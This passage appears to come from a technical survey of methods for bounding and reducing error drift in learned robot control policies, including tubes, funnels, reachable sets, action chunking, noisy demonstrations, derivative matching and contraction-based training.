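In a nonlinear system, the way an error evolves depends on where the plan is, but contraction metrics bound the distance between any two trajectories in a region. The radius √(m̄/m)·δ/(1 − ρ) therefore applies around every plan that the controlled system can follow there, and the planner can change its plan without recomputing the tube. Tsukamoto and colleagues describe planners that choose the metric and the controller together to make the tube small. One such method, control contraction metrics, designs feedback that can track any feasible plan, but it needs more computation than simpler methods to choose actions while the robot moves.

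Rawlings and colleagues use a second MPC controller as the feedback. It computes the cheapest way back to the plan, and the tube contains every state from which this costs at most d. The real state cannot leave the tube if

d ≥ c·W/(1 − γ)

where W is the largest disturbance, γ is the factor by which the cost falls at each undisturbed step, and c is the cost's Lipschitz constant. This is the Lyapunov bound again, with the cost of returning to the plan as the Lyapunov function.

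In simulations with 100 random disturbance sequences, a chemical reactor had to move from a stable operating point to an unstable one. The tube-based controller kept the runs closer together than ordinary MPC did, but it was somewhat slower because its plan could not use the coolant valve's full range. Choosing the tightened limits for such a system is hard. Rawlings and colleagues suggest testing candidate limits on random disturbances until they hold with a probability close to 1, which gives up the strict guarantee.

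### Funnels

A tube with an invariant error set needs a stable loop. A funnel only has to hold for a limited time, so it can also cover a manoeuvre during which errors grow. Majumdar and Tedrake (2016), in *Funnel Libraries for Real-Time Robust Feedback Motion Planning*, define it through a function V(t, e) of the error, which plays the part of a Lyapunov function, and a level ρ(t) that can change over time. The funnel at time t contains every error with V(t, e) ≤ ρ(t). The error cannot escape if, for every allowed disturbance,

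dV/dt < dρ/dt whenever V = ρ

In words, V grows more slowly than the level does at the edge of the funnel.

Suppose the error follows de/dt = −e + w, with |w| at most 0.1, and let V be e². The half-width of the funnel is r = √ρ, and the condition becomes dr/dt > 0.1 − r. A funnel that starts with a half-width of 0.5 can narrow to about 0.12 in three seconds. If the motors reach their limits during a sharp turn and the error instead follows de/dt = 0.2e + w, the condition becomes dr/dt > 0.2r + 0.1. A funnel that starts at 0.12 then widens to about 0.43 in two seconds and 0.63 in three.

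For a real robot, a computer has to search for V and ρ. Sums-of-squares programming does this by writing polynomials as sums of squares, which can never be negative. For the first error equation and a constant level ρ, the proof takes one line:

−dV/dt = 2e² − 2ew = (e − w)² + (ρ − 0.01) + (e² − ρ) + (0.01 − w²)

At the edge of the funnel, e² equals ρ, so the third term is zero. The square cannot be negative, and neither can the last term, because |w| is at most 0.1. So V falls at the edge whenever ρ is above 0.01, which means any half-width above 0.1 is enough.

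In general, the last two terms have unknown polynomial multipliers, which equal 1 here. The computer searches for the V, ρ and multipliers that minimise the funnel's volume. Because these unknowns multiply each other, it fixes some, optimises the others and then swaps. Each round gives a funnel no larger than the last, but the final one may not be the smallest possible. The computer can also adjust the feedback controller during the search.

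Checking the condition only at sample times makes the problem much smaller but no longer proves that the condition holds between them, although Majumdar and Tedrake cite examples where the loss of accuracy was small. Motor limits also enlarge the problem, because each motor can be at its upper limit, at its lower limit or in between, which gives up to 3^m cases for m motors. With many motors, an alternative is to require that no motor reaches its limit anywhere in the funnel, which adds few conditions but gives a wider funnel.

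### Joining funnels

A robot can follow one funnel with another if the end of the first lies inside the start of the second. In the example, flying straight for three seconds narrows the half-width from 0.5 to 0.12, and a two-second turn widens it to 0.43. The robot can then fly straight again, because 0.43 is less than 0.5. A three-second turn would widen it to 0.63, which is too large.

LQR-trees, which Tedrake and colleagues published in 2010, use this idea to cover a whole region of starting states. (LQR is the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard feedback controller.) The algorithm builds a tree of short trajectories, each with its own controller and funnel. Every funnel leads into another funnel or the goal, so a robot that starts in any funnel can reach the goal. The funnels should be as wide as possible so that a few of them cover many starting states.

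An LQR-tree can't account for obstacles that the robot discovers on the way, because computing a new tree takes too long. Majumdar and Tedrake therefore compute a library of manoeuvres and their funnels in advance, and the robot picks a sequence of manoeuvres when it sees the obstacles. The funnels should be as narrow as possible, since they have to fit between the obstacles.

Comparing funnels instead of planned paths alone can also change which manoeuvre looks safest. Majumdar and Tedrake describe an aircraft in a forest that can either roll sharply and stay far from the trees, or fly straight and pass close to them. Gusts push the aircraft much further off course during a roll, so the funnel for flying straight may miss the trees when the funnel for the roll does not. They tested the method with a small aeroplane that avoided obstacles at about 12 miles per hour in an indoor space with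 motion tracking.

### A tube around a learned policy

So far we have assumed that the largest deviation is known in advance. For a neural policy, an action certificate can provide this bound, but it must hold at every state in the tube, and the tube's size depends on the certificate.

Let a(r) be the largest certified action deviation over all states within r of the reference run. For a policy with a faulty sensor, this is the furthest that an allowed observation error can move the action in any of these states. For a learned copy, it is the largest difference from the reference policy. A wider tube contains more states, so a(r) can only grow with r. If the reference policy's loop has the exponential form of incremental input-to-state stability, with constants C and ρ, then a tube of radius r is valid if

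C·a(r)/(1 − ρ) ≤ r

The proof uses the same argument that kept a run inside the region of a local certificate. As long as the disturbed run has stayed in the tube, no deviation has exceeded a(r), so the next drift is also at most r. The smallest valid r is a fixed point, where both sides of the inequality are equal.

We can search for the tube iteratively. We first certify only the reference run and compute the tube radius that this certificate implies. We then certify that whole tube, compute the new radius, and repeat. The radius either settles or keeps growing until the tube extends outside the region where the loop is known to be stable.

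Suppose the reference is the strong controller, so C = 1 and ρ = 0.5. Suppose also that a learned copy's certified deviation is 0.01 on the reference run and grows by κ per unit of distance from that run. The condition is then 2(0.01 + κr) ≤ r.

| κ | Smallest valid radius |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.49 | 1 |
| 0.5 or more | none |

In general, when the certified deviation is ε + κr, a finite radius r exists only if Cκ < 1 − ρ, and it equals Cε/(1 − ρ − Cκ). This means each unit of drift must cause less new deviation than the loop can remove. The sum involving L + Lw that Prajapat and colleagues use for model errors levels off under the same condition, with the growth of the model's uncertainty in place of κ.

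A solution can also disappear suddenly as ε grows. For the same loop with a certified deviation of ε + r², where r is the tube radius, the radius is 0.021 at ε = 0.01, 0.2 at ε = 0.06 and 0.25 at ε = 0.0625. No radius works for larger ε.

The drift may still be small when the condition has no solution, because the certificate depends on the size of the difference between the controllers but not its direction. The weak controller, u = −0.15x, differs from the strong one by 0.55x, so κ is 0.55 and no tube exists. This result is right, because the weak controller's loop is unstable. The controller u = −1.25x also differs from the strong one by 0.55x, so the condition fails again, but its loop factor is −0.05 and its drift stays smaller than the strong controller's.

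### Reachable sets and how they grow

Reachability methods preserve information about direction by analyzing the policy and the dynamics together. The reachable set at step t contains every state the system could be in, given a set of starting states and a bound on the disturbances. To compute it, these methods bound the actions the network can choose over the current set, apply the dynamics to the set and those actions, and repeat this for the next step. Each computed set has to be slightly too large because the exact shape is too complicated to store. This excess carries over into the next step's starting set, so it builds up.

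The crudest method stores only a range for each variable. If the toy plant starts within ±0.1 under the strong controller, the action is within ±0.07. Treating the state and the action as independent gives a range of ±(0.12 + 0.07) = ±0.19 for the next state, although the true range is ±0.05. After ten steps the computed range is ±61, while the true range is about ±0.0001. The computed range grows by a factor of 1.9 per step, the same as the Lipschitz bound L, because both calculations ignore that the action offsets the state's growth.

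Keeping the relation between action and state avoids this. If the computer can show that the action is within 0.01 of −0.7x, the next state is within 0.01 of 0.5x, and the range settles at ±0.02. But the bound on a network's output usually loosens as the set of inputs grows. If the bound is loose by 0.6 times the half-width of the set, the computed set grows by 10 per cent at each step.

Computed sets in several dimensions can grow even without a network. Suppose each step rotates the state by 45 degrees about the origin, which changes no distances. The smallest upright square that contains the rotated square is 1.41 times as wide. If the computer stores an upright square after every step, the stored square is 32 times too wide after ten steps.

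### Training and planning with reachable sets

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) presents DiffReach, a tool that computes reachable sets on a graphics processor. DiffReach represents the state as a linear function of the uncertain starting state, plus a small range for what that function leaves out. A convex relaxation puts the network's output in the same form, so the relation between state and action carries over from step to step. Some earlier tools reduced the state to plain ranges before bounding the network, which discarded that relation.

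Over ten steps of a learned model, DiffReach was about 100 times as fast as a method that bounds all the steps jointly, and its sets were only slightly larger. For a quadcopter with known dynamics, a tool that stores only ranges was slightly faster than DiffReach, but up to 95 per cent of that tool's sets were infinitely large.

The computer can also split the starting set into pieces and combine the results, since the bounds are tighter on small sets. Shen and Chou tried this on a simulated arm with ten joints and a 40-dimensional state over 100 steps. The table shows the width of the region the tip of the arm could reach. Testing 100,000 sampled starting states gives a lower bound on the true width.

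| Method | Width in x | Width in y | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 0.48 | 0.63 | 1.09 |
| Reachable set, no split | 0.84 | 1.23 | 0.05 |
| Reachable set, 64 pieces | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| Reachable set, 512 pieces | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.39 |

With 512 pieces, the widths are still about 1.5 times the sampled widths. On six coupled quadcopters with a 72-dimensional state, the computed sets averaged 1.37 times the width of the sampled sets in the position dimensions. The computation took 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.14 for a single quadcopter.

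Long horizons were harder. The next table shows the median ratio of the computed set's volume to the sampled volume for a quadcopter, with horizons given as multiples of the original.

| Horizon | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model with planned actions | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Neural controller in continuous time | 1.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 18.6 |
| Neural controller, 8 pieces | 1.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 6.2 |

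These medians exclude runs whose sets became infinitely large. For the neural controller, splitting reduced the share of such runs from 42 to 24 per cent, so even the best result covers only about three quarters of runs.

Because DiffReach is differentiable, it can be used to compute how a change in a network's weights would change the size of the reachable set. Shen and Chou use this for certified training, which adds a penalty for large reachable sets to the usual training loss. Early in training the sets can be so large that the penalty gives no useful signal, so the horizon starts at one step and grows gradually. They trained dynamics models and controllers for a quadcopter and for a robot that pushes a T-shaped block. These networks were almost as accurate as those from ordinary training, and their reachable sets were much smaller over 1,000 test cases.

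The planner samples many action sequences, computes a reachable set for each, and penalizes any sequence whose set enters an unsafe region. With small disturbances, it did about as well as an ordinary planner with an ordinary model. With large ones, it succeeded more often, especially on the quadcopter. In one failure, the ordinary planner moved the pusher too close to the block and touched it by accident, and the robot could not recover. On a real robot arm, the new planner ran about ten times per second, but the reported results there were only a qualitative demonstration.

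Other terms in the cost function can outweigh a penalty, so the robot would still have to check that the chosen plan's reachable set is safe. Shen and Chou also formalise a problem in which all the uncertainty is in the starting state, so the computer would have to enlarge the set at every step to cover a new action deviation each time.

### Model errors and high dimensions

Every tube in this section relies on a model and a limit on the model's error. Shen and Chou give guarantees for the learned dynamics and suggest enlarging the sets by a measured bound on the model's error. Prajapat and colleagues obtain such a bound from a Gaussian process, which estimates the dynamics and its own uncertainty from data. With high probability, the true dynamics stay within the estimated range at every state and after every update. But the engineer must know in advance a limit on how irregular the true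 dynamics are, and setting it too low can make the tube too narrow.

One safe-exploration agent accepts a plan only if it satisfies all constraints for every model that fits the data and ends in a region already known to be safe. In a drone example, the tube is wide at first, so the drone flies cautiously. As it collects data, the range of possible models shrinks and the drone's path gets closer to the best one. Safe exploration may never find some good policies, because the agent would have to go through unsafe ones to reach them.

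The number of state variables limits which method an engineer can use. Majumdar and Tedrake note that computing reachable sets on a grid of states becomes difficult beyond about five or six dimensions. Sums-of-squares programming needs no grid, but it must find a matrix with a row for every product of state variables up to half the polynomial's degree. For polynomials of degree four, the matrix has 91 rows for a quadcopter with 12 state variables and 2,701 rows for the swarm with 72. The linear part of DiffReach's representation needs only a 72 by 73 matrix for the swarm, which is one reason DiffReach can run fast enough for planning. In exchange, its sets are looser, and Shen and Chou name long horizons and contact as the main remaining difficulties.

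## Which training methods reduce the amplification of action errors?

A tube can show that a policy keeps its drift small, but to repair a policy whose loop amplifies errors, we have to change how it learns or how it executes its actions.

### The slope of the policy error

Suppose a learned policy π̂ imitates an expert π*, and write Δ(x) = π̂(x) − π*(x) for its error in state x. On a plant like the toy one, where the action adds directly to the next state, the learned policy's loop factor is

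expert's loop factor + Δ′(x)

where Δ′ is the slope of the error. Ordinary imitation makes Δ small in the states that the expert visits, but a function can be zero at a point and still be steep there. Let the strong controller be the expert, with a loop factor of 0.5 and a run that stays at x = 0. The weak controller copies its actions there perfectly, but the slope of its error is 0.55, which raises the loop factor to 1.05. The loop stays stable only if the slope lies between −1.5 and 0.5.

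With several state variables, the slope becomes a matrix, and the dynamics determine how much each entry matters. A training method can either constrain this slope or make the loop less sensitive to it.

### Executing actions in chunks

Executing a chunk of actions without observing the state gives a policy's feedback fewer opportunities to amplify errors. This helps if the plant is stable without control, as in the two-system example by Simchowitz and colleagues. In system 1, a copy of the expert that ignores x₁ cancels the plant's own correction and multiplies an error in x₁ by 1.25 at every step.

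Suppose the same copy now observes the state once, plans several actions by simulating its own loop, and executes them all. Suppose also that it simulates the wrong plant, system 2, where its loop is stable. From the state (0.01, 0), the simulated x₂ stays at zero, so the copy plans to do nothing. The real plant then runs without control until the next observation, and x₂ can pull x₁ back.

| Actions per chunk | Growth of the x₁ error per chunk | x₁ error after 64 steps, starting from 0.01 |
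|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 15,900 |
| 4 | 1.59 | 16.9 |
| 8 | 1.52 | 0.29 |
| 16 | 0.93 | 0.0074 |
| 32 | 0.21 | 0.0004 |

Chunks of up to 15 actions still let the error grow, though more slowly per step. From 16 actions on, the error shrinks.

The general argument is similar. Suppose the real plant without control and the simulated loop are both exponentially stable, in the incremental sense, with constants C and ρ. Two runs start a chunk a distance d apart. The actions planned for i steps later differ by at most Lπ·C·ρ^i·d, and the real plant shrinks their effect over the rest of the chunk. After ℓ steps, the distance is at most

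[C·ρ^ℓ + C²·Lπ·ℓ·ρ^(ℓ−1)]·d

For C = 2, ρ = 0.9 and Lπ = 1, the bracket is below 1 once the chunk has 52 steps or more.

Zhang and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem in their 2025 paper on action chunking. The theorem assumes that the plant is stable without control, that the policies are Lipschitz, and that each chunk comes from simulating a policy in dynamics where that policy is stable. The simulated dynamics need not resemble the real ones. If the chunk is longer than a threshold, the trajectory error is at most the on-expert error times a constant that does not depend on the horizon. Both errors are sums of squared differences over the run, with the trajectory error capped at 1 per step.

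The paper describes the required chunks as short because the threshold grows only logarithmically with C and Lπ. But the threshold is also inversely proportional to ln(1/ρ), so a plant in which errors shrink by 1 per cent per step needs chunks about ten times as long as one in which they shrink by 10 per cent.

The robot also has to execute the whole chunk. If it executes only the first action before observing and planning again, it returns to the one-step loop.

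### The cost of not correcting

During a chunk, the policy can't respond to new disturbances. If the strong controller plans its chunks with a perfect model of the toy plant and a worn motor adds 0.01 to every action, the resulting drift grows by a factor of 1.2 per step within a chunk. The drift at the end of each chunk settles at 0.02 for single actions, 0.057 for chunks of 4, 0.87 for chunks of 16 and 17 for chunks of 32.

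Chunking adds only limited drift if the plant is stable. Suppose the plant multiplies state differences by 0.9 per step without control and by 0.5 with feedback. The same motor offset then produces a drift of 0.02 with feedback at every step and 0.08 with chunks of 16 actions, and the drift stays below 0.1 for any chunk length. On such a plant, chunking can greatly improve a bad feedback policy, though it makes a good one somewhat worse.

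In simulation, Zhang and colleagues trained networks on 100 demonstrations from a six-dimensional, milder version of system 1, using chunks of 1 to 16 actions. Every network had a training error of at most one in a million. Errors still grew exponentially with frequent feedback, and chunking reduced them. The researchers did not force the networks to plan with stable simulated dynamics, so the theorem's condition on the plans may not have held.

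They also tested a simulated robot arm that has to hang up a tool. Executing slightly longer action chunks raised the success rate sharply, while training the network to predict longer sequences mattered much less. In this task, the policy outputs target positions and a fast low-level controller moves the arm towards them, so the system the policy controls is stable. The HalfCheetah robot has no such controller, and chunking ruined its performance.

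### Chunks in reinforcement learning

An agent that learns from rewards must also judge from recorded experience how good a whole chunk of actions is, and this can mislead it. Suppose the records come from a controller that pushed left whenever a gust blew right. The sequence "left, left, nothing" looks excellent in the data because each push countered a gust, but an agent that replays it blindly in still air will tip over.

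Li (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking Policies*, gives conditions under which this bias stays small. If a strong form of open-loop consistency holds, the learned chunked policy is near-optimal. Almost deterministic dynamics satisfy a weak form, but this only limits the error in the estimated values, and Li constructs a six-state example in which learning still goes wrong. Under another condition, bounded optimality variability, the agent can reduce the bias by observing the state again during execution.

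In Li's practical method, the value estimate scores long chunks, which makes learning over long horizons more efficient, while the policy outputs short chunks, so the agent can react sooner. Over ten training seeds, this method outperformed all the baselines on average on the six hardest environments of OGBench, a benchmark of simulated robot and puzzle tasks. These scores measure task success, not drift, so they don't show how much of the gain came from a more stable loop.

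### Adding noise to the demonstrations

If the plant is unstable without feedback, the learner needs to see how the expert corrects errors. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a random vector of length at most σ to every action the expert executes, but record the action the expert intended.

In the two-system example, a disturbance of 0.1 in the first action moves x₁ to 0.1. The expert of system 1 responds with an extra −0.125 and the expert of system 2 with +0.094, so a single noisy demonstration is enough to tell the two systems apart.

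Noise limits the slope of the policy error. If the learned action is within 0.01 of the expert's at two states 0.2 apart, the average slope of the error between them is at most 0.1. If the states are only 0.02 apart, the slope can be as large as 1, which could destabilise the strong controller's loop. Larger noise spreads the states further apart and so limits the slope more tightly, as long as the policies are smooth enough that the error can't rise and fall sharply between the two states.

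Noise added to the actions pushes the state in the same directions as the policy's errors, because both reach the state through the actions. The noise therefore doesn't need to push the state in every direction. In directions where it has little effect, action errors also build up slowly.

The theorem assumes that the expert's loop is exponentially stable and that the dynamics, the expert and the learned policy are smooth. If half of the demonstrations are noisy, half are clean, and σ is below a limit set by the smoothness, then

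trajectory error ≤ constant · T · (on-expert error)/σ²

where T is the horizon and the on-expert error is measured on the mixed data. The exponential factor has become a linear one, even though the plant may be unstable. Under an extra assumption that very large errors are rare, the factor T applies only to the square of the on-expert error, so it matters less and less as the data grow.

The clean demonstrations are necessary. Suppose the plant is x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), with many state variables, and the expert u = −x sends the state to zero in one step. Random vectors with many components nearly all have about the same length, so the noisy states lie in a shell around zero. The data then contain no example of what the expert does at zero, where the undisturbed run stays. A smooth policy can fit all the noisy data and still have an error at zero proportional to σ², which one clean demonstration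 exposes.

On HalfCheetah, one round of noisy demonstrations worked about as well as DAgger and DART, an earlier method that adjusts the noise over several rounds. On Humanoid, DAgger and DART sometimes did worse than simple noise. Zhang and colleagues used noise of up to about 0.4 per motor on HalfCheetah, where the motor range is −1 to 1. At this noise level, policies trained on the disturbed actions instead of the intended ones performed extremely poorly.

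The theorem requires smooth dynamics, so it does not cover contact. It also requires an expert who can recover from the noise, and Zhang and colleagues caution that equal noise in all directions may be unsuitable for highly dexterous robots.

### Matching the expert's derivatives

A learner can also match the expert's slope directly. TaSIL (Pfrommer et al., 2022) trains the policy to match the Taylor expansion of the expert's policy, which includes its derivatives as well as its actions. In the two-system example, the derivative with respect to x₁ is −1.25 for one expert and 0.9375 for the other, so a learner that matches its expert's derivative would stabilise the plant. But the learner needs to know how the expert's action would change in directions the expert never moved, which a computer controller can supply but a human demonstrator can't.

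Cheng and colleagues avoid this requirement by using only differences between consecutive recorded steps. With ẋ for the change in state and u̇ for the change in action, they minimise

‖π(x) − u‖² + ‖∇π(x)·ẋ − u̇‖²

where ∇π is the matrix of the policy's derivatives. The second term needs only the product of ∇π and ẋ, which is cheap to compute. Cheng and colleagues prove that the policy error along the expert's path after a time t is at most its starting value plus t times the largest mismatch in the rate of change. A mismatch of 0.001 per second can therefore add at most 0.01 in ten seconds.

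This signal covers only the direction in which the expert moved, and the paper's drift bound still has an exponential factor. In the two-system demonstrations, x₁ never changes, so the extra term does not constrain how the learner responds to x₁. A learner could therefore satisfy both terms exactly and still diverge.

The method nevertheless improved scores substantially when data were scarce. Cheng and colleagues trained policies for Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d on only 10,000 recorded steps per task. They started from TD3+BC, an algorithm that trains a policy for high reward while keeping its actions close to the recorded ones. Adding derivative matching raised the average score over 12 tasks from 13.6 to 39.9, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level. With expert data, the score rose from 2.7 to 82.3 on Walker2d but only from 1.7 to 3.9 on HalfCheetah. On 50 OGBench tasks, the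 average gains were smaller, between 6 and 13 points for each of four algorithms.

The trained policies also changed their actions less from step to step. The experiments did not measure drift or the slope of the policy error in other directions, so they don't show that the loop absorbs errors better.

### Penalising the spread of imagined runs

The methods so far compare the policy with an expert. An agent that learns only from rewards has no expert, but it can use a model of the environment to check whether its own runs diverge.

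Young and Pugeault added such a check to Dreamer V3, whose learned model is random, so repeated predictions from the same state differ. During training, the model predicts three runs of 15 steps under the current policy. At each step, the algorithm computes the variance across the three runs of the predicted state and of the model's internal memory, and adds both to the policy's loss. The policy can therefore lower its loss by earning more reward or by keeping the runs close together.

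The penalty is a rough stand-in for the maximal Lyapunov exponent. If each predicted step adds the same amount of noise, the variance after 15 steps is about 24 times as large with the weak controller as with the strong one. But a policy can also lower the penalty without changing how errors grow, by steering towards states where the model is more confident.

The table shows the averages over three training seeds.

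| Task | Exponent, standard | Exponent, with penalty | Return, standard | Return, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 0.033 | −0.028 | 870 | 881 |
| Balancing a pole | 0.025 | 0.023 | 979 | 971 |
| Swinging a pole up | 0.015 | 0.024 | 781 | 866 |
| Walker standing | 0.169 | 0.065 | 973 | 962 |
| Walker walking | 0.161 | 0.141 | 949 | 951 |
| Walker running | 0.135 | 0.111 | 646 | 698 |
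| Cheetah running | 0.034 | 0.028 | 738 | 675 |

The exponent fell on six of the seven tasks but became negative on only one. The time a small error took to grow a thousandfold rose only slightly for the walking robot, from 43 steps to 49, but rose from 41 to 106 steps for the standing robot.

Young and Pugeault then added random noise to the observations on six of the tasks. The penalty improved the return on four of them and made little difference on the walker's standing task and the cheetah. The exponent fell most on the standing task and rose only on the pole swing-up, where the return improved. The penalty may therefore make policies more robust in some way that the exponent does not capture. The method offers no guarantee, and Young and Pugeault note that it may work less well where the learned model is poor.

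### Training with a contraction condition

A contraction metric could provide the missing guarantee. *ContractionPPO* (Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2026) trains one together with a PPO policy for legged robots. A small network maps the robot's full state x to a matrix Θ(x), which gives the metric M(x) = ΘᵀΘ. Training uses a simulator, so the metric network can receive the position and velocity of the robot's body, while the policy receives only the robot's own sensor readings. The robot doesn't need the metric network after training.

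With e for the difference between the actual and the desired state, the squared length in the metric is V = eᵀMe. The training loss includes the penalty

max(0, (dV/dt + αV)/V + ε)

which is zero when V shrinks at the rate α with a margin ε to spare. Another penalty keeps the eigenvalues of M within fixed limits. If the contraction condition holds throughout a region and a disturbance pushes the state by at most d̄ per second, the drift settles below 2√(m̄/m)·d̄/α, where m and m̄ are those limits. This is the tube from contraction theory, with a factor of 2 because the length shrinks only at the rate α/2 when its square shrinks at α. The paper's formula omits this factor.

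The weak point is the proof that the condition holds. The penalty checks it only in states that occur during training, and only for the particular difference e in each state. To cover the whole region, Zinage and colleagues add up several constants that limit how strongly the dynamics, the policy and the metric can vary. The robot passes their test if the sum is smaller than α.

This test can't be right as printed, because a larger α requires faster convergence but makes the test easier to pass. The proof adds α in one step and subtracts it in a later one. For a plant that never moves, all the constants in the sum are zero, so the plant passes for every positive α, even though two states that start a metre apart stay a metre apart. With the sign corrected, the sum plus α would have to be negative, which is impossible because α is positive and no term in the sum is negative. Like Lipschitz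 constants, the terms measure only magnitudes, so they can't show that the feedback pulls states together. A valid certificate would have to check the matrix inequality itself over the whole region.

The theorem also assumes that the dynamics are smooth and that the robot never leaves the region covered in training. Feet striking the ground violate the first assumption, and the second may not hold if the robot can fall.

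The experiments therefore support using the penalty as a training aid. A four-legged Unitree Go1 robot had to hold a handstand on a moving platform while staying inside a circle of radius 0.8 m. The table shows the share of 2,500 episodes that ended in failure.

| Method | Failures |
|---|---|
| ContractionPPO | 0% |
| RMA, which adapts to terrain and load | 20% |
| PPO | 99% |
| TumblerNet | 100% |
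| ContractionPPO with a fixed metric | 100% |

The paper's text gives different averages, including 10 per cent for ContractionPPO and 38 per cent for RMA, without explaining the difference. ContractionPPO had the fewest failures in both sets of figures. The version with a fixed metric always failed, possibly because the metric was ordinary distance and a balancing robot may have to let some distances grow before they shrink.

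In a wind tunnel, the real robot held its handstand inside the circle at wind speeds of up to 9.6 metres per second, although it had not been trained in wind that strong. Zinage and colleagues do not report how many wind trials they ran.

### What each method has to know about the dynamics

| Method | Knowledge of the dynamics | Other requirements | Proven limit on drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action chunking | The plant is stable without feedback, and roughly how fast it forgets errors | Plans that are stable in some simulated dynamics | Same at every horizon, relative to the imitation error |
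| Noise injection | The dynamics are smooth | An expert who recovers from the noise | Grows linearly with the horizon |
| Derivative matching on recorded data | None for training | Consecutive recorded steps | Grows exponentially with the horizon |
| Spread penalty in Dreamer V3 | A learned model that predicts the spread well | None | None |
| ContractionPPO | A simulator that gives the full state | A region that the robot never leaves | Same at every horizon, if someone verifies the contraction condition |

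Chunking's bound applies to the squared error summed over the whole run, and the constants in the first two rows may be large. An engineer who has only recorded data and doesn't know whether the plant is stable can use derivative matching, but can't rely on its bound over a long horizon. If the engineer can run the expert again, noisy demonstrations give a much stronger guarantee for smooth dynamics. Chunking and noisy demonstrations have the strongest theorems among the imitation methods, and they can be combined. On the tool-hanging task with 50 demonstrations, adding noise also improved the results of chunked policies.

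### Why a less sensitive policy can be worse

A simpler idea is to penalise a policy for changing its action when the state changes slightly. The toy plant shows how this penalty differs from the others. With the policy u = −kx, the plant's loop factor is 1.2 − k.

| What the penalty measures | Gain k that minimises it | Loop factor |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the policy | 0 | 1.2 |
| Slope of the error relative to the strong controller | 0.7 | 0.5 |
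| Growth of differences in the closed loop | 1.2 | 0 |

The sensitivity penalty favours a policy that does nothing, because it penalises corrections in the right and wrong directions equally. The reward normally prevents that extreme, but the penalty still pulls the gain towards zero. Weaker feedback does much less harm on a plant that is stable without control than on an unstable one.

Cheng and colleagues compared derivative matching with three ways of limiting sensitivity, again using TD3+BC and 10,000 recorded steps. CAPS and L2C2 penalise differences between actions in nearby states, and LipsNet limits the network's Lipschitz constant.

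| Method | Average score, nine tasks | Walker2d, expert data |
|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 14.7 | 2.7 |
| With CAPS | 26.3 | 3.9 |
| With L2C2 | 27.8 | 7.4 |
| With LipsNet | 14.7 | 13.8 |
| With derivative matching | 45.8 | 82.3 |

The two penalties helped on average, but less than derivative matching. LipsNet made no difference on average and lowered the score on five of the nine tasks. Cheng and colleagues attribute the weaker results to penalties on artificial states outside the data and to a network too constrained to fit the data. They did not measure how strongly each policy corrected errors, so weak feedback is only another possible cause.

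ContractionPPO also limits its policy's Lipschitz constant, but its loss includes the contraction penalty, which rises when the feedback becomes too weak to pull the state back towards its target.
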